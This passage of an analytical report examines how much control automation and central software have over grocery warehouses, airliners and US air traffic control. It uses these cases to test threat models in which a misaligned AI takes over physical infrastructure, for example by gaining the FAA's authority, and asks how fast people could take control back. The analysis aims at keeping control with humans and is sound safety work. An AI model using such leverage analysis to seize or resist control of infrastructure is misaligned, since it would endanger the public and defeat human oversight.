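|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind of automation | 20–25% | 30% | – |
| Mobile robots or driverless vehicles | 10% | 15% or more | Up to 100 million square feet |
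| Fully automated storage and retrieval | 3–5% | 3–5% | About 10 million square feet |

Some buildings have both mobile robots and automated storage, so the share with robots of either kind is probably between 15% and 20%. Prologis based its figures on its own properties and customer surveys. It also has a commercial interest in arguing, as it does in its paper, that automation won't reduce the need for warehouse space. The figures cover only modern buildings, and older ones probably have fewer robots.

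Other surveys give very different figures because they count different things. Automated Warehouse's *Mecalux, MIT study shows warehouse automation expands the workforce* reports that 56.4% of the warehouses in one survey had automated picking. That figure includes "pick-to-light" systems, in which a lamp shows a worker which item to take. L.E.K. Consulting's *US Warehouse Automation’s Next Act* (2026) classes the same technology as "manual picking with minimal support".

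L.E.K. surveyed 200 people who make decisions about warehouse automation, using a scale of automation from 0 to 4. A warehouse at level 0 is entirely manual and may track its stock on paper, while one at level 4 has almost no operators. The average in 2025 was 2.04, roughly the level of a building with conveyors and machines that wrap and label. Companies with the largest buildings averaged about 2.9. People with an automation budget probably work in more automated warehouses than most, so the true average may be lower.

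Amazon's fleet is unusually large. The North American warehouse industry bought about 36,700 robots in 2025, according to ITIF's *Robot Purchases in North American Warehousing Industry Totaled $1.2B* (2026). That is less than 4% of the number Amazon has deployed. Purchases in the first half of 2026 were only 2% higher than in the same period of 2025.

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, expects much faster change. It predicts that half of new warehouses built in developed markets will be "human-optional" by 2030, with people needed only for exceptions. But new warehouses are a small part of the total. L.E.K. puts existing US warehouse space at more than 20 billion square feet, so the 10 million square feet of fully automated storage that Prologis counts each year adds about 0.05%.

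Warehouses have a stronger financial reason to automate than ports. More than 80% of the operators L.E.K. surveyed said their automation paid for itself within two years, whereas some US ports expected to wait 10 to 20 years or more. This supports the argument that competition will push companies to hand work to machines, but competition also seems to favour partial automation. Prologis estimates that flexible equipment such as mobile robots needs about a third of the capital of a fully automated system and gives about one and a half times the gain in output per dollar. A company that wants the best return will often buy robots that help its workers and leave the difficult jobs to people.

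### Ocado's grid

Ocado began as an online grocer and now also sells its warehouse technology to other retailers. Its warehouses hold groceries in plastic bins, which stand in deep stacks with no aisles between them. Wheeled robots drive along a grid of rails on top of the stacks.

Suppose a customer orders a jar of pasta sauce. The control software finds a bin with the sauce in it and sends a robot to the grid square above the bin's stack. If other bins are on top of that bin, robots move them first, as port cranes do to reach a container at the bottom of a pile. The robot then lowers a gripper, pulls the bin up and takes it to a picking station. A person there moves the jar into the customer's order, and a robot returns the bin to the grid.

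At some sites, robotic arms on the grid do part of the picking. Ocado had installed 265 arms worldwide by July 2025, according to Grocery Gazette's *Ocado H1 profits surge as tech division drives growth* (2025), or about a dozen per warehouse if it had spread them evenly. Ocado Group's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) reports that 14 of its 23 warehouses had robotic picking on the grid a year later. People may still pick many of the items at those 14.

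All the robots on the grid share one surface, so one system has to coordinate them. A Kiva robot can plan its own route across a fairly open floor, but a badly timed move on the grid could block many other robots, which makes central control more useful there.

The retailers that use Ocado's technology include Ocado's own grocery business in the UK, Kroger in the US, Sobeys in Canada and Bon Preu in Spain. Some customers start without a robotic warehouse. Lotte in South Korea and Panda in Saudi Arabia began using Ocado's platform in 2025, according to Ocado Group's *Half Year Results 2025* (2025), but a warehouse in Busan was still due to open in July 2026. Asda, a large British supermarket, plans to move its online business to the platform in early 2027. AJ Bell's *Ocado backs cash flow view but shares slump after mixed half-year* lists five more warehouses planned after Busan: two in Tokyo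 and one each in Barcelona, Phoenix and Seoul.

Ocado's network has hardly grown, though. Its technology was running in 22 warehouses in July 2024, and the company planned to reach 25, according to Morningstar's *Ocado raises guidance as revenue grows 13% in first half*. Two years later there were only 23, because Kroger and Sobeys sites had closed. Quilter's *Ocado results highlight just how challenging a year it has been* (2026) says the Phoenix warehouse is two years late and Lotte's next one has been delayed until 2029.

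These closures are slight evidence against the idea that automation is always hard to reverse. The MIRI author expects that taking control back from AI will seem too costly, but retailers can close a robotic warehouse when the business case for it fails. They can do this partly because grocers have other ways to supply their customers. If every company in an industry had closed its conventional warehouses, they would have much less choice.

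### Symbotic's boxes

Symbotic's main customers supply shops. Shops usually order goods such as tinned soup by the case, so most of the robots can handle sealed boxes instead of individual tins. This avoids much of the difficulty that Amazon's picking robot has with mixed products.

Symbotic's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to investors, describes the process:

1. Large robotic arms lift whole layers of boxes off an arriving pallet, and other robots separate them.
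2. Each box goes through a short tunnel where cameras and sensors measure it and check it for damage. A worker repairs or rejects any box that fails.
3. A lift carries the box to one of several storage levels. A mobile robot slides prongs under it and takes it to a free space, which could be almost anywhere in the structure.
4. When a shop needs the box, a robot retrieves it, and the software puts it in sequence with the rest of the order.
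5. Two arms stack the boxes on a new pallet, placing one every two seconds on average. They can arrange the pallet to match the aisles of a particular shop.

The robots can exceed 20 miles per hour, and the software re-evaluates every outstanding task several times a second. Symbotic's systems shipped more than eight million boxes a day in late 2025, or roughly 160,000 per system.

Symbotic calls its software "A.I.-powered", but it defines AI broadly enough to include almost any program that reduces the need for human decisions. Much of the work it describes, such as choosing a storage space or a route, is the kind that conventional scheduling software has handled for years. Learned software is getting closer to doing this work, as the traffic system that Symbotic developed with MIT shows.

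By June 2026, Symbotic had 56 systems operating and was installing another 77, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026). Its customers include Walmart, the supermarket chain Albertsons, and the grocery distributors C&S and United Natural Foods. Walmart's earlier contract covers all 42 of its regional distribution centres in the US, and work on every system is due to begin by the end of 2029.

In October 2026 Walmart committed about $6 billion more for work at 25 regional centres and in other parts of the Americas, starting with Mexico. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Walmart's Robot Warehouse Partner Symbotic Just Had Its First Profitable Year* that most of this work will take effect in later years. The earlier contract covered every US centre, so the new one probably adds equipment to some of them. Symbotic is also installing smaller systems for online orders at two Walmart shops. A further order for 400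 shops is possible, but Walmart has not placed it.

### How dark is a "dark" warehouse?

"Dark" warehouses, which Amazon's Tye Brady dismissed, are also called "lights-out" warehouses. Symbotic writes that its box-handling system "can approach true 'lights-out' operation", which it defines as running all the time with no human intervention.

The claim covers only the system, not the rest of the warehouse. Someone has to move pallets from the truck to where the first robot can reach them, and deal with damaged boxes. When a shop needs less than a full case, the case has to be cut open and its contents sorted into crates. In Symbotic's systems for online orders, people still pick the individual products.

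The robots also need mechanics. In September 2025 Symbotic had about 2,000 full-time employees, and roughly half of them worked at customers' sites, installing, testing and maintaining equipment. There were about ten such workers for every system then running or under construction, not counting the customers' own staff. Customers also send robots and parts to Symbotic's repair centre in Massachusetts.

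This is still a large change from a conventional distribution centre, which Symbotic says can need hundreds or thousands of people to move pallets and select boxes. If a few dozen could run the same building, the company would save a lot of money. But an AI would still need those few dozen, and their skills would be the hardest to replace.

Gartner's phrase "human-optional" has the same weakness, because Gartner still expects people to handle exceptions, and exceptions are routine in a grocery warehouse. If a system that moves 160,000 boxes a day rejected one in a thousand, people would have to handle 160 boxes every day.

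### One supplier, many warehouses

A shared supplier might be able to direct machines in several companies' warehouses at once, or its failure might only leave those companies without a service.

Symbotic usually builds a system, runs it for a limited time and then hands daily operation to the customer. It also sells training and continues to maintain the software, in Walmart's case for at least 15 years. After the handover, Walmart's staff run the system day to day and Symbotic's engineers maintain the program that moves the boxes, so the arrangement looks much more like shared maintenance than shared command.

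But the transfer can take years. Walmart pays Symbotic to run the systems in the first four distribution centres until three years after Walmart accepts the last system in each building, and Walmart can ask for the same service elsewhere. Symbotic earned $37 million from running customers' systems in the three months to June 2026, 49% more than a year before. The number of working systems rose by 33%, so Symbotic may be running a larger share of them or charging more to do so.

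Besides making equipment, Ocado runs its own logistics business, which had revenue of £428 million in the first half of 2026. Ocado Group (2025) reported that it had significantly increased the number of its specialists working alongside retailers to help improve their logistics. A specialist who advises a grocer has influence over the warehouse, but far less than someone who can steer its robots.

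The clearest way for one organisation to direct machines that handle many companies' goods is to sell the use of a warehouse instead of the equipment. Exol, a joint venture owned by Symbotic and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, offers this service. Exol, called GreenBox until recently, agreed to buy at least $7.5 billion of Symbotic's systems over six years. A company that rents space from Exol may never operate a robot, because Exol can do that for all its customers. Exol's position would then resemble Amazon's, though it is starting much smaller.

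Maintaining software gives a supplier weaker reach. If Symbotic installed the same faulty program in many buildings, they could all stop at once, as Transnet's terminals did, and their owners would have to wait for the same engineers. Defective parts could have a similar effect. Symbotic's August 2026 filing lists the timing and cost of product replacements and recalls among the factors that could affect its results.

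Copies of one traffic program in 50 warehouses could all have the same fault without working together on a plan. Each would be handling its own warehouse's orders, with no practical reason to exchange information with the others. Karnofsky's worry about cooperating copies would become more relevant if suppliers replaced these narrow programs with more general AI.

Competition between suppliers limits how far any one fault can spread. Symbotic names a dozen rivals, including Ocado, and Gartner describes the market for warehouse robots as highly fragmented. Competition between customers also limits the spread. Walmart's contract restricts Symbotic's sales to one company, which the annual report does not name. Walmart also owned about 13% of Symbotic in 2025, and the family that controls Symbotic also controls C&S. A grocer might hesitate to depend on a supplier so closely tied to its competitors.

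American grocery distribution is more concentrated than the warehouse market as a whole, since Walmart, Albertsons, C&S and United Natural Foods all use Symbotic. But Symbotic also depends on its customers. Walmart and Exol account for the vast majority of its $22.5 billion in outstanding orders, so Walmart probably has more power over Symbotic than Symbotic has over Walmart.

Control within each company is likely to become more centralised. A warehouse with several makes of robot needs software to coordinate them, and Gartner expects most companies to buy a platform for this. L.E.K. Consulting found that automation software was operators' highest priority for future spending. Incompatible equipment is an obstacle to anyone trying to direct all the machines, including an AI, and these platforms are designed to remove it. L.E.K. found that AI is currently used mainly for forecasting, planning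 and answering staff's questions, while other software controls the machines.

### The five questions, answered for grocery warehouses

1. How much of the work do machines do? Symbotic's robots do nearly all the handling of sealed boxes between the arriving pallet and the departing one. Ocado's fetch the bins and, at most sites, pick some of the products. The average US warehouse has conveyors and a lot of people.

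2. How many machines does one control point direct? It directs the robots in one installation, and a large building may have more than one. Symbotic and Ocado each support dozens of installations or nearly so, but supporting them does not amount to directing them. Exol is the arrangement to watch, because it could combine one operator with many customers.

3. What can those machines physically do? A Symbotic robot moving at 20 miles per hour could badly hurt a mechanic, though its normal work is inside a storage structure where nobody else needs to be. Fire is another hazard in a building packed with goods, and Symbotic advertises better fire suppression in its newest design. As for useful work, an AI has no need of pasta sauce. People do, so a grocery warehouse offers more leverage through a stoppage than one full of paperbacks.

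4. Which steps need a person? People unload trucks, deal with damaged boxes, repair robots, pick many of the individual products and drive the deliveries. At the shop, someone has to put the food on the shelves.

5. How fast can people stop the system, or carry on by hand? Stopping it should be simple, but working around it would be harder than in most warehouses. An Ocado grid has no aisles to walk down, and Symbotic stores boxes as little as 10 millimetres apart, in places that only make sense to the software. Spare robots can replace a broken one, which is no help if the software itself has failed. The better protection is outside the building, in the stock already in the shops and in the many warehouses where people can still walk to a shelf and pick up a box. Fresh food gives them only a few days to do it.

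## Airliners and their pilots

An airliner that breaks down in flight has to keep flying until it can land, whereas a broken warehouse robot can stay where it is. Airlines therefore keep trained pilots in the cockpit even during hours when they have little to do. European rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone for part of the flight, and a study of the proposal for the European regulator describes in detail what the second pilot contributes.

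### From the gate to the runway

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls to hold a height, speed and direction, or to follow a route, that someone else has chosen. The pilots enter the route before departure and change it when the weather or an air traffic controller requires. The autopilot is a little like a Kiva robot, because it works out how to move but not where to go.

Pilots steer the aircraft to the runway and normally fly the take-off by hand. They usually switch on the autopilot soon afterwards, and it can do most of the steering during the climb, the cruise and the descent. The pilots still talk to controllers, lower the wheels, set the flaps (the parts of the wing that let the aircraft fly slowly) and decide whether it is safe to land. Many airliners can land automatically by following radio signals from a suitably equipped runway, which is most useful when the pilots can't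 see the runway. When the landing isn't automatic, a pilot usually flies the last few minutes by hand.

Automation can do more of the flying than it does in ordinary service. An Airbus A350 has taxied, taken off and landed by itself while its two pilots kept their hands just above the controls, according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*. This is good evidence that automation can handle every phase of a flight when things go to plan, but much weaker evidence that it can handle emergencies.

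The cruise is where pilots have least to do. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, note that there are fairly long periods of cruise in which nobody expects the pilots to do anything. They carried out their study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and they went through the events that can end such a quiet period:

- In severe turbulence, a pilot has to warn the cabin, find out whether anyone is hurt and sometimes disconnect the system that controls engine power.
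- If an engine fails, the pilots have to work out which one it was, follow the right procedure and almost always descend.
- A fuel leak may be hard to locate, and once the pilots have confirmed it they typically have to land as soon as possible.
- If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the pilots have about 15 to 30 seconds to put on oxygen masks before they can no longer think clearly.

During cruise, the pilots are mostly humans on the loop, watching the autopilot. They can become humans in the loop within seconds, and several of these events require decisions the autopilot doesn't make, such as which airport to divert to.

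### Software between the pilot and the wing

On many modern airliners, software affects the flight even when the autopilot is off. These airliners are fly-by-wire, meaning that moving the control stick sends a signal to a computer, which moves the surfaces on the wings and tail. On an Airbus A320, one such computer is the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC). According to The Flying Engineer, it passes commands from the pilot's stick to the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose.

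Because the pilot's commands go through a computer, the designers can set limits on them. In normal operation, the software on Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners stops a pilot from rolling the aircraft too far or flying so slowly that the wings lose lift. If certain sensors or computers fail, the software drops some of these limits and gives the pilot more direct control. The limits protect passengers from a pilot's mistakes, but they also mean that the software can sometimes override the pilot.

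This makes an airliner different from the machines in earlier sections. A warehouse robot's built-in controller can usually make a doubtful situation safe by stopping, but a flight-control computer has to keep producing correct commands until the aircraft is on the ground.

In October 2025, one of these computers malfunctioned on a JetBlue flight. The nose of the A320-family aircraft dropped without any command from the pilots, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) reports 15 injuries. The autopilot stayed on throughout but did not command the descent. The fault was in the computer that turns commands into movements, a layer below the autopilot. Investigators found that intense solar radiation may have corrupted the computer's data.

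The two pilots landed the aircraft, but having them on board didn't prevent the injuries. Supervision works best against problems that develop slowly enough for someone to notice and respond. A sudden movement of the aircraft can hurt people before a pilot can react.

### Changing 6,000 aircraft in three days

Airbus responded on 28 November 2025 by asking airlines to act immediately on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, more than half of those in service worldwide. EASA made this compulsory with an emergency directive. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, any aircraft not modified by 30 November would have to stay on the ground.

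Most of the aircraft could be fixed with a software change. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident*, described it as a simple cockpit update that would take a jet out of service only briefly. About 1,000 older aircraft could not be fixed so easily. The Flying Engineer gives a lower share of simple cases, about two-thirds of the fleet.

The work went faster than either estimate suggested. On 1 December, Airbus (2025) announced that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the modification. Airlines had therefore dealt with more than 98% of the fleet in about three days, including most of the older jets that had looked difficult.

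This is evidence that control over airliner software is centralised. One manufacturer's decision, backed by one regulator, changed the flight software of thousands of aircraft belonging to many airlines in many countries. These aircraft were, in Vermeer and colleagues' phrase, a software update away from behaving differently. None of the port operators or warehouse suppliers described so far has made a change on that scale so quickly.

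But somebody had to go to each aircraft to install the update, which could not be sent to all of them at once from a distant computer. Airlines knew what they were installing and why, the regulator had ordered it, and the whole industry was watching. The update was quick because thousands of people agreed that it was necessary. A central organisation can direct a fleet this quickly only while those people trust it.

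The fault affected more aircraft than any single airline's mistakes could have, because they all shared a design. An airline with aircraft from two manufacturers would have kept part of its fleet flying even with its A320s grounded, much as separate software protected the Durban terminal.

### An aeroplane that landed itself

Some small aircraft have Autoland, a system sold by Garmin, an American maker of navigation equipment. Unlike an ordinary autopilot, it can take over in an emergency, fly to an airport and land without anybody's help.

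Garmin Autoland's first real use came on 20 December 2025, according to McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*. A Beechcraft King Air, a small aircraft with two propellers, lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots on board. FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland passes first real world test* reports that the system activated by itself and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. Nobody was hurt.

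Both pilots were conscious and could have switched the system off, but they left it on and watched it work because the flying conditions were complicated. The system had responded to an emergency that could have made them pass out, and it could not detect that they were still conscious. This design is sensible for a last resort, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a pilot was fit to continue an ordinary flight.

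The aircraft dated from 1984, and King Air Magazine reports that a workshop had fitted Autoland to it only in February 2025. Evidently, even an old small aircraft can be given a great deal of automation. But one successful landing can't show how often the system would fail, and an airline would need far more evidence before relying on it with 200 passengers on board.

The King Air also shows how people can hand over control in advance. The owner chose to install a system that could take over from the pilots. When it did, the pilots judged that it was flying well and let it continue, but they could still take back control. If a misaligned AI were flying, that ability would matter more than how well the AI could fly.

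### Why there are two pilots

According to EASA, European rules require two pilots "at the controls" on any commercial flight in a jet or in an aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Commercial flights that rely on instruments or take place at night also need two pilots, except in turboprops with nine seats or fewer.

One pilot can already be alone at the controls for a while, when the other goes to the toilet or takes "controlled rest", a nap of up to 45 minutes in quiet conditions. After the nap, the rested pilot has to wait another 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking control.

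Manufacturers want to make these periods much longer. Under their proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, for two to two and a half hours at a time. They argue that cockpits are already automated enough to allow this, and that new equipment could make up for the absent pilot, for example by monitoring the one flying for signs of illness and starting an emergency descent if the cabin lost pressure. Later, a single pilot could fly the whole flight.

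The proposal is a good test of the hand-over argument, because much of the second pilot's work in the cruise is checking, which is easier to remove than physical work. But while a warehouse can decide for itself to remove a supervisor, an airline can't remove a pilot until the regulator changes the rules, and EASA requires flights with fewer pilots to be as safe as flights with two.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

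EASA's study examined whether one pilot could be as safe as two during cruise. A group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre first described how two pilots handle each kind of event, from a routine change of shift to an engine failure, then worked out what would change if one of them were asleep. The group also reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers and surveyed pilots across Europe.

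Two experiments used realistic simulators. One used an A320 simulator to study tiredness, boredom and grogginess after sleep. The other used an A350 simulator to study normal flights and equipment failures. The resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and hear what had happened.

| What the second pilot provides | What Rutten and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Noticing that a colleague is ill | In an earlier experiment, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle signs. No available equipment detects as many kinds of illness. |
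| Staying alert | 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue during the period with one pilot. |
| Immediate help | A pilot who has just woken may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. |
| Checking decisions | One pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and corrected it only after the other returned. |
| Freedom to leave the seat | Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, which is less than the 150-minute shift. |

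The mistake over the airport shows, in a small way, what people add even when they never touch the controls. The lone pilot had a working autopilot and every instrument in the cockpit, but it took a second person going through the decision again to correct it. Rutten and colleagues think a computer could cross-check some predictable tasks, but certainly not all of them with current technology.

Cabin crew could check on the pilot, perhaps every 15 minutes. If the pilot fell ill at a random moment between checks, the next check would come seven and a half minutes later on average, five times as long as a colleague in the next seat took to notice. The crew might also miss subtler signs, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

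Some of the results favoured the manufacturers. In the simulator, pilots who had just woken did not perform measurably worse, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had cut short a rest period. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, which made the task much easier. The experiment on tiredness also had few participants, so it could easily have missed an effect.

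The researchers concluded in June 2025 that nobody could currently show that one pilot in the cruise was as safe as two. They found that today's cockpit isn't ready, but left open whether a future one could be. Manufacturers had not given them details of the new equipment, so they could not judge how well it would work.

They also found surprisingly little financial reason to make the change. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training. They would save money only if regulators also let pilots stay on duty longer, and the researchers saw no sign that regulators would. The proposal is meant to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, so manufacturers presumably expect the duty rules to change eventually.

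### The regulator's decision

EASA accepted the result and removed one-pilot cruising from its strategic priorities in the *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025). The 2026 edition of EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Volume II* listed the related work on new rules as on hold. EASA has also renamed that work, and the new title refers to "smart cockpits" instead of smaller crews. Regulators had already put off a decision on smaller crews until the end of the decade, as FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reported.

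Manufacturers can keep developing the technology, but they have less reason to hurry without support from regulators. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expected advanced automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly to remain at the research stage for some years.

Pilots' unions want the idea dropped. The European Cockpit Association argues that the idea is meant to stretch the limits on how long crews can fly, and that the industry would next move to a single pilot for the whole flight. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, told the assembly of the UN's aviation agency that automation can make two pilots safer but can't make up for a missing one. IFALPA doubts that anyone could ever manage the new dangers well enough, which goes further than the European study it cites in support.

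On 6 December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign, bringing in unions for cabin crew, ground staff, engineers and air traffic controllers. According to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, manufacturers are still proposing the change and some airlines back it. Jason Ambrosi, the president of the largest American pilots' union, said that two pilots check each other's work, share the load when something goes wrong and take over if one of them falls ill. Unions want to protect jobs as well as passengers, but the European researchers independently found problems that match all three of Ambrosi's points.

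American regulators recently moved in the same direction on a smaller scale. For 40 years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed a single pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that would otherwise need two. It withdrew that permission in September 2026, affecting roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency was concerned about safety and had found "widespread noncompliance" with its conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

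These are small jets with conventional cockpits, so the decision is weak evidence about automation, but it shows that a regulator can put a person back after decades without one. The MIRI author warns that people will find it too costly to take back control, which doesn't fit this case, though reversing a rule for 1,250 business jets costs far less than reversing one for the world's airlines.

EASA has not permanently ruled out smaller crews. It writes on its page about the study that a smart cockpit might one day allow new ways of operating. The cockpit would have to reduce the pilots' workload, monitor their alertness and prevent security threats, and it would first have to be shown to be useful on normal flights with two pilots. Under this cautious approach, the equipment airlines install to help two pilots would also produce the evidence for flying with one.

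AI may be part of that equipment. EASA is writing rules for trustworthy AI in aviation and expects to adopt the first of them in 2027. At an EASA event in September 2026, developers showed systems that help pilots make decisions, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Such a system could affect a flight without moving the controls if the pilots came to follow its advice, though with two pilots it would have to persuade at least two people.

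### Could someone fly an airliner from the ground?

EASA's documents contain no sign that anyone can fly an airliner in ordinary service from the ground, although remote operation is spreading in ports. The rules are based on having pilots on board, and EASA mentions "ground assistance" only as one of the things that might compensate for a smaller crew in future.

In the arrangement that Rutten and colleagues studied, if a pilot collapsed while alone in the cockpit, the autopilot would keep the aircraft steady until the other pilot woke up and got there. Much of their report covers how long this could take and how groggy the waking pilot might be. Most of that problem would disappear if a person on the ground could take over.

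This evidence is indirect and concerns airliners as they are now. It still shows that they differ clearly from HHLA's new quay cranes, which operators can run only from a control room, because an airliner's controls are in the same place as the people authorized to use them.

### The five questions, answered for an airliner

1. How much of the work do machines do? Measured in hours, they do nearly all the steering on a long flight. Measured in decisions, they do much less. The pilots choose the route, prepare the aircraft for landing and deal with whatever the autopilot can't.

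2. How many machines does one control point direct? A cockpit directs one aircraft. Controllers and airlines influence many flights at once, but mostly by telling pilots what to do. The manufacturer has the widest reach, since it can change the software of thousands of aircraft within days, with the help of a regulator and a great many engineers.

3. What can those machines physically do? An airliner can carry hundreds of people at high speed, so a serious failure in one aircraft can kill more people than any accident with a crane or a warehouse robot is likely to. Its useful work is valuable but narrow. It can take people and freight to another continent in a day, provided that somebody loads it, fuels it and has a runway ready at the other end.

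4. Which steps need a person? In practice, pilots taxi the aircraft, take off, usually land it and handle emergencies. In the cruise, the law requires two of them even when there is nothing to do. That second requirement is the easier one to remove, because it needs only a change in the rules, but regulators have so far declined to make it.

5. How fast can people stop the system, or carry on by hand? Pilots can switch off the autopilot in a moment and fly the aircraft themselves, which gives every flight a trained manual fallback that few ports or warehouses can match. On a fly-by-wire aircraft they still depend on the flight-control computers to carry out their commands. Regulators can also keep a whole fleet on the ground, as EASA was ready to do with the A320s. Airlines would then have to find other aircraft, and for a model that common there may not be enough.

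## Air traffic control and airline operations

Airlines plan the routes of their flights, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by telling pilots to change direction, height or speed. In the United States, the FAA is responsible for air traffic control. It can't move an airliner without its pilots, but it can stop more traffic at once than any company that runs ports or warehouses. On 13 November 2026, it stopped nearly all departures in the country for almost five hours.

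### From a flight plan to a turn in the air

Hours before a flight from Atlanta to New York, the airline's dispatchers plan the route and fuel, and its operations centre assigns an aircraft and a crew. At the FAA's national Command Center, managers compare the flights airlines want to operate with what airports and airspace can handle. If they expect thunderstorms over New York, they may hold the aircraft at its gate.

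Controllers in the airport tower direct a departing aircraft to the runway and clear it to take off. Controllers at an approach facility then guide it away from the airport, and an en-route centre takes over for the cruise. The FAA has 22 of these centres, and each can manage the airspace above several states, as Aerocorner's *An FAA Equipment Outage and Northeast Storms Grounded Over 1,000 US Flights* explains.

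A controller sees each aircraft as a labelled symbol on a screen. To keep aircraft apart, the controller tells pilots by radio to turn or change altitude. A pilot repeats the instruction so the controller can catch mistakes, then sets the autopilot or moves the controls. Some instructions arrive as text, but a pilot still has to accept them.

In the Kiva warehouse, the Job Manager sent its decisions directly to robots. In air traffic control, computers show where aircraft are and do much of the planning, but an aircraft normally changes course only after a human controller gives an instruction and a human pilot carries it out. Pilots can also refuse an instruction that would endanger the flight.

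Airliners have another protection that doesn't depend on anything on the ground. Equipment on board detects nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if one comes dangerously close. Pilots follow these instructions even if a controller has just given them different ones.

### The power to keep aircraft on the ground

The FAA's legal authority covers the whole country. US law requires the head of the agency to "control the use of the navigable airspace", according to the FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order*. The agency used this authority in November 2025, when it announced a temporary 10% cut in flights at 40 busy airports (FAA, 2025). This was during a government shutdown, when controllers were working without pay and staffing problems were increasing.

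This shows how much central control can exist without automation. The FAA could tell airlines to fly less and expect them to obey, so it didn't need to send a command to any aircraft. It was also short of people rather than machines, which shows how much the system depends on its controllers.

The FAA's power is mostly the power to prohibit. It can ground every airliner in the country, but it can't get one into the air without an airline, a crew and people to load and fuel it. An AI that acquired the FAA's authority would have the same limitation, and it would keep that authority only while airlines believed its orders came from the FAA.

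### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

That Friday afternoon, a flood of data on the FAA's telecommunications network disrupted older air traffic control equipment. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, and the trouble spread to several approach facilities. At about 3:30 pm Eastern Time, the FAA halted departures nationwide. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) gives the agency's account.

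About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air. Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), compared the experience to driving on a highway when a row of error lights appears on the dashboard. He said in an interview for *Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp* (Hurt, 2026) that controllers had to work out what was wrong while still landing aircraft.

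All 3,500 aircraft landed safely. The failure was partial, and controllers still had enough radio frequencies and radar feeds to talk to aircraft and track them. Medical, police and military flights continued. Departures resumed at 8:15 pm, four and three-quarter hours after they stopped.

Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, decided to ground the aircraft; the failure did not ground them by itself. *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, told a House committee that the agency knew only that the system was overloaded and that lives would be at risk if it failed. Bedford recalled Duffy telling the team to do what they needed to do if they weren't completely sure it was safe.

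Maersk and Transnet made the same kind of choice when they shut down systems that were partly working. The FAA had a stronger reason, because directing air traffic with bad information could lead to the loss of aircraft, not just the containers a port would lose.

Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, including 9,082 cancelled by major airlines. Not all of these cancellations were due to the ground stop, and the FAA has not said how many were. More than 10,000 flights were late, according to *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026).

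The airlines took much longer to recover than the FAA. Officials expected schedules to be back to normal by the end of Sunday, according to Scripps News' *FAA says air travel is safe as airlines clear backlog* (2026), and Hurt found few cancellations in Atlanta on Monday morning, so the recovery took roughly ten times as long as the stop. An aircraft stuck in Denver on Friday night can't operate Saturday's first flight from Boston, and a crew that has waited all evening may legally have to rest before flying. Airline software can help rearrange the schedule, but it can't move the aircraft and crews back into position.

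### Three explanations for one failure

The FAA found no indication of a cyberattack. The trouble began while L3Harris, the contractor that owns and operates the network, was installing new equipment at a remote site. Bedford, Duffy and the company have since given different explanations, according to the Associated Press's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026).

Bedford blamed a bad installation, saying that technicians had failed to install the equipment in October and that when they returned in November, one of them forced the installation through without knowing about a fault in the line. Duffy told senators the next day that the contractor had set up the equipment wrongly and that its technicians at the site couldn't monitor the network properly. L3Harris said that two types of equipment were incompatible. All three accounts could be partly right, since technicians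 are more likely to make mistakes when setting up incompatible equipment.

Duffy admitted that the FAA should have supervised the contractor much more closely, and said people with the right skills were hard to find. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). The company welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had not handed over its test records.

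PASS, a union for other FAA staff, including technicians, said nobody had carried out a risk assessment before the work, according to *Yikes* (Schlappig, 2026). The union has an interest in criticising contractors, who may do work its members could do, but its complaint is consistent with Duffy's admission about oversight.

Duffy promised that "this particular incident will not happen again", but similar failures are harder to rule out, because one installation at one site had disrupted more than three-quarters of the en-route centres. Each centre controls its own airspace, but they all depend on the same network, much as Transnet's terminals in different cities depended on the same software.

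None of these stoppages was attributed to AI. They show how far a stoppage can spread, but in none of them did anyone steer an aircraft from outside the cockpit.

### Earlier failures

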